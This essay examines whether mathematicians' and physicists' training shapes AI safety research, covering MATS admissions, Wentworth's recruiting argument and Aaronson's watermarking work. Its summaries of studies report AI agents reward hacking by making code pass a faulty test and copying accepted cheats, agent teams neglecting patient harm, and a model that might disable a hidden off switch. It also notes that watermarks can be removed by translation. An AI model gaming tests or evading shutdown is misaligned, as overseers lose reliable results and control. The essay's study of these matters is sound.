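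The 2026 FAQ appeals to beauty more openly. Its author finds parts of alignment, such as Löb's theorem and embedded agency, as beautiful as anything in pure mathematics. The author admits that the mathematics closer to machine learning is less attractive, but adds that AI models can now do the matrix multiplication. On this view, people still contribute the taste to choose the right questions, and nobody has better taste than mathematicians. Levine's experience seems to conflict with this, since Levine handed part of the job of choosing questions to the models. McAllister's account of taste suggests a further doubt, because mathematicians acquired theirs from successes in mathematics. The FAQ also covers security, economics and the political work of slowing AI down.

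MATS appeals to the same audience more soberly, advertising a theory track for people with "deep mathematical maturity" who want to work on problems that will still matter when AI systems are far more capable.

Beautiful problems could also become a way to avoid the subject. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who thinks many unsolved safety problems are mathematical and that Tsimerman's departure was the real story of the year. He also thinks mathematicians cope with heavy things by focusing on "enticing little puzzles", which he calls their way of dissociating. If he is right, an attractive problem may bring people into the field without making them more likely to ask whether solving it would help.

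Nobody has counted the mathematicians who have moved into AI safety, and most of the testimony about their motives comes from a few people who were already trying to recruit others. Levine's collection has been public for only a few months. MAISI's first semester could provide better evidence, because its visitors will have similar training and will arrive at the same time. The institute could ask each visitor at the start and end of the semester which safety questions they most want to work on, and publish both sets of answers. If it invited a few biologists or security engineers to the same seminars, it could also compare their answers with the mathematicians'.

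## Which safety questions are under-studied, and is researchers' training the cause?

The open problems that Levine printed all concern toy models or idealised agents. Critics had complained for years that AI safety research was too narrow, usually meaning that it neglected five subjects: how people behave when they supervise or rely on AI systems, how institutions adapt to AI, how AI systems affect one another, what happens after a company deploys a system, and whose values it should follow. If training in mathematics or physics causes this neglect, the people who take up these subjects should be those with other training, and money, access and hiring should not explain the neglect equally well.

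### What the critics blame

An early complaint came from Irving and Askell (2019), who both worked at OpenAI at the time. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they pointed out that one approach to alignment is to learn what people want by asking them questions, and that people's answers depend on their biases and on how researchers ask the questions.

Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. One system might recommend a holiday in Bali, the other might object that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and the first might reply that an express service takes only two weeks. Irving and Askell hoped that the most convincing argument would also be the true one, but they expected this to depend on the judge, because debate would help a good judge but might make a poor one do worse.

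Suppose a debate has 11 exchanges, the judge assesses each one correctly with probability p, and the side that wins most exchanges wins the debate. The true answer wins about 75% of the time if p is 0.6, but only about 25% of the time if p is 0.4. Better debaters can't fix this, so someone has to measure how accurate real judges are.

Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge. They thought machine learning, the background of most safety researchers, was not enough preparation for this, and asked for help from psychologists, economists and political scientists, among others. They also announced that OpenAI was hiring social scientists full-time.

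The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a broader criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought researchers could not answer the most important questions with the field's technical agenda, and wanted a "sociotechnical" approach that studies an AI system together with the people and organisations around it. A hospital's diagnostic model, for example, may be accurate in tests and still harm patients if doctors stop checking its advice. Nelson has since argued for what she calls "thick alignment", which she discusses in the podcast *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026).

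Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the field sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk hold the community together, and each of these activities draws in people who share those ideas. Their typical recruit is a computer science undergraduate who joins a student group, reads the forums and goes on to build language models at a company.

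None of these critics blames mathematics or physics. Irving and Askell worried about a shortage of skills among machine learning researchers, Lazar and Nelson about a technical agenda, and Ahmed and colleagues about shared beliefs. All of them could be right about the gaps even if physicists' training had no effect.

### Which gaps remain?

The size of the gaps depends partly on what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that any effort to prevent harm from AI should count, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, which the field has often treated as marginal. By that definition, many of the researchers who seem to be missing from AI safety already work on it under the name AI ethics.

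By headcount, institutions at least are not neglected. The 2025 estimate put nearly as many people in governance, policy and advocacy as in technical research, though many in the first group campaign or advise instead of doing research. There appears to be no recent count of the people who study human judgement, deployment or the choice of values.

The alignment researchers who answered the 2024 survey by Berg and colleagues generally did not think that current work covered the range of plausible approaches well, and more than 55% wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theory, including provably safe designs. Theory is the most mathematical of this work, so its unpopularity is hard to reconcile with the idea that mathematicians' taste dominates the field. Berg and colleagues suspected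 that people preferred evaluations and interpretability because those areas offered visible, measurable and prestigious progress. Their company works on neglected approaches, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Companies also study deployment. In 2025 Anthropic researchers analysed millions of conversations with Claude to see what work people used it for, and the physicists Amodei and Kaplan were co-authors. Few outsiders could have done this study, whatever their degree, because they don't have access to the conversations.

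Research on interacting AI systems has grown fastest. Several studies from 2026 put many agents into situations that economists have long used to study people:

- **Social dilemmas.** *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated competition between selfish and cooperative strategies. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate in every game. In groups of four, cooperative ones remained common in two of the games.
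- **Scarce resources.** *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that more sophisticated agents can help or harm a group, depending on how much of the resource there is for each agent.
- **Traffic.** Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave agents a choice of two roads and a shared forecast about what the others would do. The forecast discouraged them from moving to the quieter road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

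Ezaki and colleagues work at a centre for science and technology in Tokyo, and one of them also belongs to an aeronautics department. Despite their technical background, they studied how people and machines behave together.

### Nine agents and a sepsis test

Two studies from November 2026 allow a closer comparison because both examine why AI agents behave worse in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received 400 artificial patient records, and the researchers scored the program on 100 others, 28 of which were for patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal.

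The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program can do both. To catch 95% of 28 cases, it must treat at least 27 patients, and the average cost is then at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445

At $1,000 a patient, a program can treat only 14 people, so even a perfect one would miss half the cases. The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, and the share of cases their program caught showed which they had favoured.

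In the basic team, a project manager split the work among eight coders, who could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about 5 for the other two.

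More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in the 1960s among bystanders to emergencies. A coder assigned one part of the sepsis program may never run the whole program, or may notice that it sends sick patients home but decide that fixing it is someone else's job.

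A team should have an advantage here because only one member has to notice the problem. If a single agent tests the finished program 90% of the time, a team of nine matches it when each member independently does so 23% of the time, since 1 − 0.77⁹ is about 0.9. A team does worse only if its members are much less likely to check than an agent working alone.

To test the explanation, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. They estimated how many more cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, before and after adjusting for those three behaviours.

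| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, percentage points | After adjustment | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder with authority to change any part of the program. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and it seems to have made everyone more cautious without making them check more.

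Nobody assigned the three behaviours at random, so the adjustment can't prove that they caused the difference. A manager who gave clear instructions might have produced both more testing and a better program. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's result. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Changing the teams gave better evidence. On the sepsis task, teams given both a lead and a document reliably returned to the single agent's standard, while teams whose agents reviewed each other's work did not.

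### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, committing to the design and analysis of each in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code for particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

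Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, each usually labeled as accepted or rejected. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows an accepted cheat | 94% |
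| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer has judged | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing an empty record | 32% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheated | 44% |
| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheated | 2% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of the 172 cheats it judged, so rejecting a cheat gave limited protection once others could see it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. After the same warning from an honest agent, 20% cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82% when it had been accepted, so the warning worked much better before acceptance.

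Vaid explains this with research on descriptive norms, according to which people tend to do what they see others in their group doing. Some of the results suggest a simpler explanation. All 84 agents copied the cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, but 72 of 84 still copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Among agents working alone that were told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, perhaps because they took this as permission. Seeing a cheat also gave agents code that worked when every honest solution had failed.

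Vaid discusses both possibilities, permission and a ready-made method, but still treats the acceptance label as a group norm. A social explanation may come naturally to a psychologist, as phase transitions do to a physicist, so researchers from any field may need someone with different training to challenge their interpretation.

The effect also has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

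### A physicist and a psychologist

The lead researchers have very different training. Srinivasan has a bachelor's degree in physics, a master's in mathematics and a doctorate in computer science, and then worked on AI policy at the Brookings Institution. Of his co-authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has a doctorate in biophysics, according to Neurotree's *Jascha Sohl-Dickstein*, and Morgan Matthews led organisations that worked to reduce nuclear risks, according to Constellation. Vaid's 2024 CV lists degrees in psychology and social sciences and a doctorate in communication, with a focus on media psychology.

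So a team led by someone trained in physics, mathematics and computer science chose a classic question from social psychology, in the same month that a psychologist published on a closely related one. This is evidence against the strong claim that technical training keeps researchers away from social questions, but it is only one pair of studies, and Srinivasan's time in policy may have broadened his interests. Several members of his team had also helped write an earlier paper that found the gap between teams and single agents, and their new study followed up on it.

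Mathematicians have their own way into the subject. In the volunteer's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each of n people gains b if anybody acts, and whoever acts pays a cost c. When everyone is indifferent between acting and waiting, the chance that nobody acts is

(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, a person alone always acts, but in a group of nine there is a 7.5% chance that nobody does. The coding agents had no personal cost to avoid, so this model doesn't explain their behaviour. In 2025, Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao, whom Srinivasan and colleagues cite, used a different formal theory to reach a similar practical conclusion, that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility.

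Timing is a simpler explanation for the earlier neglect of interacting agents. Teams of AI agents came into wide use only recently, and researchers with several kinds of training began to study them soon after. Vaid cites at least ten works from 2026 on groups of agents.

The same explanation doesn't work for the lack of research on people, who could have been studied all along. Neither study included human participants, although Vaid is well qualified to run experiments on them. Recruiting 20,000 software agents is much cheaper than recruiting 20,000 volunteers and doesn't require an ethics review, so a psychologist can have as much reason as a physicist to study agents instead of people.

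### Employers, funders and friends

Company priorities could produce several of the gaps even if researchers' training had no effect. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. The employee said the review "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". If so, the review would discourage research on harm from the company's own products, whether a physicist or a sociologist proposed it.

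Access and funding also affected the study of agent teams. Anthropic's fellowship programme paid for it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models because Anthropic's software for running agents was the easiest to use, and they also had access to a preview version of Mythos.

Most of the nonprofits depend on a few donors. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with advanced AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient also funds. Hendrycks has attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Two academic researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave a similar account of its appeal in 2024, writing, "Funders need grant recipients."

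Pressure to work quickly probably discourages research on people in particular. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. A study that has to recruit participants or follow a hospital for a year looks even less attractive to someone who expects AI to transform the world soon.

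Hiring through personal contacts can then preserve a field's original mix of people. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. A field that hires this way could keep attracting physicists long after it stopped having a reason to prefer them.

These explanations make different predictions. If company review is responsible, researchers should change topics when they leave a company. If funding is responsible, the same people should change topics when a donor's priorities change. If training is responsible, they should keep asking similar questions after either change.

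### What MATS applicants want, and what MATS rewards

MATS, the training programme, compared the research interests of 719 men and women who applied to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Interest in mechanistic interpretability skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance most towards women. MATS suggested that fields of study might explain this, since men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics and about 60% in mathematics, while women make up about 60% in the humanities.

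This is a guess, and it fits poorly with the finding that women were also more likely than men to be interested in cooperative AI, which uses a good deal of game theory. Differences in background also have to be large to produce even a modest difference in interests. Suppose 60% of the men and 30% of the women studied physics or software engineering, and interpretability appeals to half of them and 30% of everyone else. Then it appeals to 42% of the men and 36% of the women, a gap of only 6 points. MATS could test its guess by comparing men and women who have the same degree.

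In 2026 MATS also used a formula to help decide whom to admit. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* explains that about 2,200 people applied and about 600 reached the final stage, where mentors ranked them for about 120 places. For the empirical track, a language model graded each applicant, and MATS combined the grades as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

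Technical execution made up 35% of the score MATS gave applicants. Within that share, machine learning engineering counted for 50%, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%, so mathematics made up 7% of the whole score and machine learning engineering 17.5%. MATS also multiplied the grade for research skills by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was adjacent to the projects they had applied for, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

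Three imaginary applicants, graded out of ten, illustrate the effect. One is a psychologist and one a mathematician, both excellent researchers whose experience counts as only distantly relevant. The third is a student with decent, directly relevant experience.

| Grade | Psychologist | Mathematician | Machine learning student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Machine learning engineering | 4 | 4 | 8 |
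| Software engineering | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Soft skills | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| **Score without the discount** | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| **Score with the discount** | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.5 |

The mathematician's perfect grade is worth only 0.35 points more than the psychologist's average one, while the discount lowers each of their scores by 1.8 points. In this track, the formula favours people who already do similar work and gives mathematicians only a small advantage over social scientists. MATS has other tracks for theory and policy, so it doesn't turn away everyone this formula would rank low. But a psychologist who wants to run experiments on AI systems might well apply to the empirical track.

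### How to isolate the effect of training

All of this evidence comes from people who chose their own degrees, so a taste for tidy problems could explain both the degree and the research topic. Programmes, employers and funders then choose which of these people to admit, hire or fund. Comparing physicists and psychologists who now work in AI safety mixes the effects of training with the effects of these choices.

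MATS could measure the effect of its filter with records it already has. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off for the final stage have almost the same score, so any large difference in their later research would probably come from reaching that stage. MATS could also recalculate every applicant's score without the discount for distant experience, to see which disciplines and research interests the discount had excluded.

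To isolate the effect of training, someone would have to assign it at random. MATS could give half of its 120 fellows a few weeks of experimental psychology and the other half a few weeks of statistical physics, then ask everyone which safety questions they most wanted to pursue. If 20% of the physics group chose a question about people or institutions, about 43% of the psychology group would have to do so for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a smaller effect would take several cohorts. So short a course is a poor substitute for a doctorate, but a clear difference between the groups would still be better evidence that training shapes researchers' questions than any comparison of researchers by degree.

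## Would recruiting more mathematicians and physicists help?

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that AI safety was attracting the wrong people and needed physicists. The essay started a long dispute among researchers and recruiters. Most of the evidence on both sides is anecdotal, but Scott Aaronson's record at OpenAI and figures from MATS make it possible to check some of the claims.

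### From easy problems to physicists

Wentworth began his argument by assuming that most alignment research was streetlighting, meaning that people chose problems because they were easy.

1. **Selection rewards easy problems.** Two imaginary graduates, Alice and Bob, each get a few months to do research. Alice studies how to make an AI system reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob studies debate and produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. Nobody can easily measure whether his work makes humanity safer.
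2. **Newcomers flinch.** Carol starts on the same problem as Alice and notices that someone who tampers with a system's sensors could make a disaster undetectable. She sees no way to begin, turns to something easier within seconds, and finds a justification afterwards.
3. **Physicists see footholds.** In Wentworth's experience, physicists who understood the hard problems tended to see ways to attack them immediately.
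4. **The field recruits people with too little training.** Wentworth blamed student effective altruism clubs, which mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He put the necessary level at roughly that of a physics postdoc, though he has only a first degree himself.
5. **Physicists need their own community.** Otherwise the existing field would draw them back to easy problems.

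Selection can have a large effect even if nobody prefers easy problems. Suppose 50 newcomers work on easy problems and 50 on hard ones, and each year 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second get enough results to continue. After two years, the expected number still working is 32 on easy problems and 0.5 on hard ones. If the 50 people on hard problems were physicists with a 50% chance of useful results each year, 12 or 13 would remain. But a funder who waited three years before judging anyone could keep all 50, whatever their degrees. The selection argument therefore supports changing how funders judge people at least as much as it supports recruiting physicists. One researcher who had left alignment similarly complained that funders advertised a desperate need for talent and then wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas.

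The claim about footholds rests mainly on Wentworth's impressions. He pointed to the people at ILIAD, the conference on alignment theory, but physicists who saw no way to attack alignment would have had little reason to attend. He later said he valued physicists less for their intelligence than for how much applied mathematics they know, which helps them spot analogies with problems they can already solve. This is plausible, but people who work by analogy will tend to find problems that suit their tools, whether or not those problems matter most. Wentworth also thought that doctorates in almost all other technical fields gave people less general skill, so his essay makes no special case for mathematicians.

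### When an easy problem is the right choice

One reviewer on LessWrong replied that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation. If a hard problem is 100 times as valuable to solve as an easy one, but the chance of success is 500 times smaller, a researcher should choose the easy one.

The calculation changes if safety requires solving both problems. Suppose researchers have a 90% chance of solving the easy problem and a 1% chance of solving the hard one, so the chance of solving both is 0.9%. Making the easy solution certain would raise this to 1%, but improving the odds on the hard problem from 1% to 2% would raise it to 1.8%, a gain nine times as large. Wentworth thinks alignment contains bottlenecks of this kind. Many of his critics expect several imperfect safeguards to cover one another's gaps, as in the "Swiss cheese" model of industrial safety, where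 each layer has holes but in different places.

Even theorists disagree about which work addresses the bottlenecks. In a later discussion, one argued that interpretability, singular learning theory and neuroscience all describe minds at too low a level, and compared them to trying to learn arithmetic by studying a calculator's transistors. Another offered heredity as a counterexample, since molecules and genes explain why children resemble their parents. If the first theorist is right, some of the ILIAD members whom Wentworth admired are working on the wrong thing too.

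The LessWrong reviewer thought that 80% of Wentworth's essay was a complaint about taste by someone who preferred physics-style approaches. If so, recruiting physicists would change the field's taste. That would help only if their taste suited the problem better, and Wentworth offered little evidence that it does.

### Who the trainees are

The reviewer also said that Wentworth had misdescribed the technical background of MATS scholars. Ryan Kidd of MATS, in his slides for *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, described the median scholar in one 2024 cohort as a 26-year-old master's student who scored 520 out of 600 on a programming test. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 60% of the former scholars surveyed had a master's degree or a doctorate. In *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, the programme said that about 10% of its scholars were postdocs and that it hoped for more.

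The typical MATS scholar is therefore more advanced than an undergraduate but less advanced than a postdoc. Wentworth could reply that he was describing the much larger group of students who first hear about alignment in a university club, most of whom MATS never admits. The figures also don't show how much physics or mathematics the scholars knew, and his argument depends on that.

Kidd, who has a doctorate in physics, doesn't think people need a doctorate to do AI safety research. In his first month in the field, someone told him that newcomers had to work out which "tier of god-tier" they belonged to. He took this to mean that a physics doctorate did not automatically qualify him for the work.

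### Olympiad medallists in France

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had recruited for AI safety in France, thought he had already tested something like Wentworth's proposal. About two years before the essay, he recruited mainly for exceptional intellectual ability. He organised a symposium on corrigibility (keeping AI systems correctable) and approached International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the École normale supérieure in Paris, one of France's most selective schools.

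Segerie reported that the approach failed, and that the people who succeeded in the long run were motivated, reasoned well, shared their work online, belonged to the effective altruism movement and had read Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. Segerie predicted that in a room of skilled physicists, few would want to work on alignment, and those few would not produce good research.

This is more direct evidence than Wentworth offered, but there are several problems with it:

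- **The recruits were students.** Another person familiar with the French groups replied that they had found no doctoral students to work on alignment but had not tried to.
- **Segerie selected for ability.** Wentworth wanted people with years of technical knowledge, which a brilliant 20-year-old may lack.
- **The numbers were probably small.** If one in 20 such students would eventually do important work, there is a 36% chance that a group of 20 would include none.
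- **The students were all very able.** Differences in intelligence within such a group could easily matter less than motivation, even if intelligence is essential.
- **The existing field defined success.** If the field rewards easy problems, as Wentworth believes, doing well in it says little about someone's ability to solve hard ones.

Others in the discussion agreed with Segerie that technical skill was not the main shortage. One had met extremely capable people who could probably solve hard problems but had not thought much about which solutions would help. Another thought that alignment required an unusual willingness to stay confused, and pointed out that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first idea of special relativity to the finished theory. A third warned that such examples leave out the obsessive people who spent ten years on a bad idea.

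Segerie also doubted that the field's greatest achievements were in alignment theory. His list of recent successes included a public statement on AI risk, companies' safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, demonstrations of deceptive models, and SB 1047, a proposed California law that the governor vetoed. Little of this required advanced physics. But it mostly concerned awareness and risk management, and it doesn't show that companies won't need a technical solution later.

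### A complexity theorist at OpenAI

Segerie's other example was Aaronson, the theoretical computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2022. Segerie thought Aaronson had done exactly what Wentworth criticised, by applying techniques from his old field to a convenient problem. Aaronson's accounts largely confirm that he chose his problem this way. In *OpenAI!*, he wrote that he wanted a question he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on, and that he expected to continue his work on computational complexity in a new domain.

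In an interview with Filan (2023), Aaronson described spending his first summer looking for anything a theoretical computer scientist could contribute. After trolls impersonated people on his blog, he realized that language models would make impersonation, propaganda and cheating on essays much easier. All of these depend on hiding the model's involvement, so he designed a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the model's text.

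A language model assigns a probability pᵢ to each possible next token, and a program normally picks one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. The program picks the token with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Suppose "hill" has a probability of 0.8 and "slope" 0.2, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.3. The values are 0.5^1.25 = 0.42 and 0.3⁵ = 0.002, so the program picks "hill". It would have picked "slope" only if the number for "slope" had been above 0.84.

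The rule does not change the probabilities. Picking the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. If rᵢ is random, this quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate, so the program picks "slope" exactly 20% of the time. The watermark therefore does not reduce the quality of the text.

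To detect the watermark, someone with the key works out r for every token in a text and adds up the values of ln(1/(1 − r)). These average 1 per token in ordinary text. In watermarked text, they average 1.5 if the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens each time, because the rule favours large values of r. Over 100 tokens, the total would be about 100 for ordinary text and 150 for watermarked text, each with a standard deviation of 10 or 11. The signal is weak when the next token is almost certain. Aaronson proved that the length of text required grows with 1/δ², where δ is the average uncertainty per token, so halving the uncertainty quadruples the text needed.

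Aaronson liked having "a clean computer science problem" about which he could prove something. He contrasted it with looking inside a language model, which he considered hugely important but almost entirely empirical. His taste and training clearly affected his choice, but they explain his method better than the question he worked on. Edward Tian, an undergraduate at Princeton, and some of Aaronson's colleagues at OpenAI were also trying to detect AI-written text, but they did it by training classifiers. Other researchers independently came up with watermarks like Aaronson's.

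The watermark survives small edits, but a student can remove it by asking for an essay in French and then translating it. In 2024 Aaronson planned to spend his last months at OpenAI moving the method towards deployment (*Openness on OpenAI*). In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk from October 2025, he reported that OpenAI had never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers. Google DeepMind uses a very similar scheme but has given few people access to the detector. Segerie is therefore right that the work has done little for safety so far, but this is partly because OpenAI did not deploy the watermark and Google DeepMind restricted access to its detector.

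Aaronson defends his approach as normal science. In *Reform AI Alignment*, he argued that researchers need either data or a clear mathematical theory as an outside check on whether they are wrong, and he thought alignment had lacked both for years. He also expects AI systems to be bad at deceiving people before they become good at it, which would let researchers improve their methods along the way. Wentworth is most worried about cases where that feedback fails, such as when a system hides a disaster by tampering with its sensors. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how the danger will develop, and recruiting more physicists would not settle it.

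Aaronson also tried problems closer to the centre of alignment. OpenAI's alignment team most wanted to know whether theorems about weak verifiers checking powerful but untrustworthy provers could help people supervise AI. These theorems require a mathematical statement to check, and Aaronson suggested that writing one for "this AI will do what I want" might be 90% of the problem. He also considered using cryptography to hide an off switch in a model's weights, so that even the model could not find it. But the model might still disable the switch by blocking any output that resembled shutting down, or train a successor without one. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a switch that a model can't remove.

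This record counts against the idea that technical ability prevents streetlighting, because few people have more technical ability than Aaronson. But it doesn't show that recruits like him are useless. His former student Paul Christiano also moved from quantum computing to AI safety, and Aaronson credits him with bringing ideas from complexity theory into the field, including debate. Critics may call debate streetlighting too, as Wentworth did with Bob, but people with other training took it up as a research programme.

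### When AI can prove the theorems

Since Wentworth wrote, AI has changed what a mathematician or physicist can add. In September 2025, Aaronson described how GPT-5 had helped with a proof in quantum complexity theory (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought the model could get a researcher unstuck but almost certainly could not write the whole paper. A year later, AI systems were settling some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

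Using AI to prove theorems speeds up only the proving part of a project. If stating the problem takes a share s of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole project becomes 1/s times as fast. That makes it ten times as fast when stating the problem is 10% of the work, but only 11% faster when it is 90%, which is Aaronson's rough figure for alignment.

Aaronson's experience suggests that good problems were already scarce. In the 2025 talk, he said that finding them was his central difficulty and that after several years he still had no systematic way to do it. His group in Texas was advertising for problems as well as students.

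Work by Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, shows what posing a problem can involve. Christiano had asked a precise question about ARC's no-coincidence principle. Suppose a network takes 20 bits and produces ten numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. All ten should be negative for about one input in 1,024, or about 1,000 of the roughly one million possible inputs. If no input gives ten negative numbers, Christiano would expect a reason that people can check.

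Christiano's question makes sense only if a random network treats different inputs almost independently, and some random networks give nearly the same output for every input. Aaronson and Dunbar showed that very wide random networks avoid this problem exactly when the function in each unit averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The commonly used function ReLU doesn't average zero, but it does after subtracting a suitable constant. They still haven't answered Christiano's question, but their result shows which of these networks it makes sense to ask about.

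Posing questions may not stay a speciality of human mathematicians for long, because Levine's models also proposed problems, and one found a gap in a published proof. AI also weakens Wentworth's case for physicists in particular. He valued their broad knowledge of mathematical tools, but language models are trained on text about the tools of every field. People would still be needed to judge whether a definition captures the danger they are worried about, but a philosopher or a security engineer might be as good at that as a physicist.

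### Would the recruits strengthen AI companies?

Recruiting could also backfire if the newcomers make AI more capable. Physicists led the work on scaling laws that helped companies plan larger models. Christiano helped develop training from human feedback, which was meant to align models but also made chatbots much more useful. Both cases involved people who cared about safety, so caring about safety is not enough to prevent this.

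*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that within five months, 61% of scholars were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing related work, and 17% had not found employment. Only 6% were building skills in industry outside AI safety. This suggests that few trainees leave quickly, but these scholars had already chosen a safety programme and stayed for an extension. The figures don't separate physicists from others, and five months is too short to show where people will settle. Mathematicians who become interested in AI because it can prove theorems may find companies more attractive, since they have the strongest models.

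Companies also influence which safety ideas succeed. Wentworth imagined a chief executive who hears from two safety experts. One thinks alignment is incompatible with racing to build powerful AI, and the other has a theory under which the two might just be compatible. The executive adopts the second theory, perhaps sincerely. When Aaronson joined OpenAI, he acknowledged that he couldn't prove the company wasn't hiring him for appearances, though his conversations there had impressed him. More recruits would not remove this influence if companies still decided whom to hire and what to deploy.

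### One community or two?

Wentworth wanted physicists to work mostly apart from the existing field, in a community that would reward progress on hard problems. Another theorist shared part of his concern, worrying that foundational research may find it harder to attract people and money or to sustain a coherent discussion as experiments on current systems come to dominate the field. The theorist also thought that an additional researcher would be more valuable in foundational research, because so few people do it.

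An organiser of ILIAD was flattered by Wentworth's praise but didn't want the conference to become a side in a culture war. The organiser considered mathematical work neglected and potentially crucial, but also valued sparse autoencoders, alarming demonstrations and research on debate. Theorists, the organiser thought, would eventually have to engage with such ordinary methods. Adam Shai, who had found belief states inside small transformers, warned that people easily fool themselves with beautiful ideas. He thought researchers who reject the mainstream should prove their point with a concrete experiment or model.

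MIRI is the closest thing AI safety has to a test of working in isolation. A theorist it had supported credited it with important progress in agent foundations, but thought it had become something of an echo chamber, ignored earlier research and looked for problems to fit its methods. That is one person's judgement, and MIRI also worked on problems that hardly anyone else would have funded. Its isolation may have made both the progress and the mistakes more likely.

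The histories of econophysics and radio astronomy suggest that the danger is losing critics. AI safety theorists could have their own funding and seminars and still let outsiders test their claims, as ARC did with its prize contest. No contest can test a theory about AI systems that nobody has built, so theorists who study such systems would lose the most by separating from people who disagree with them.
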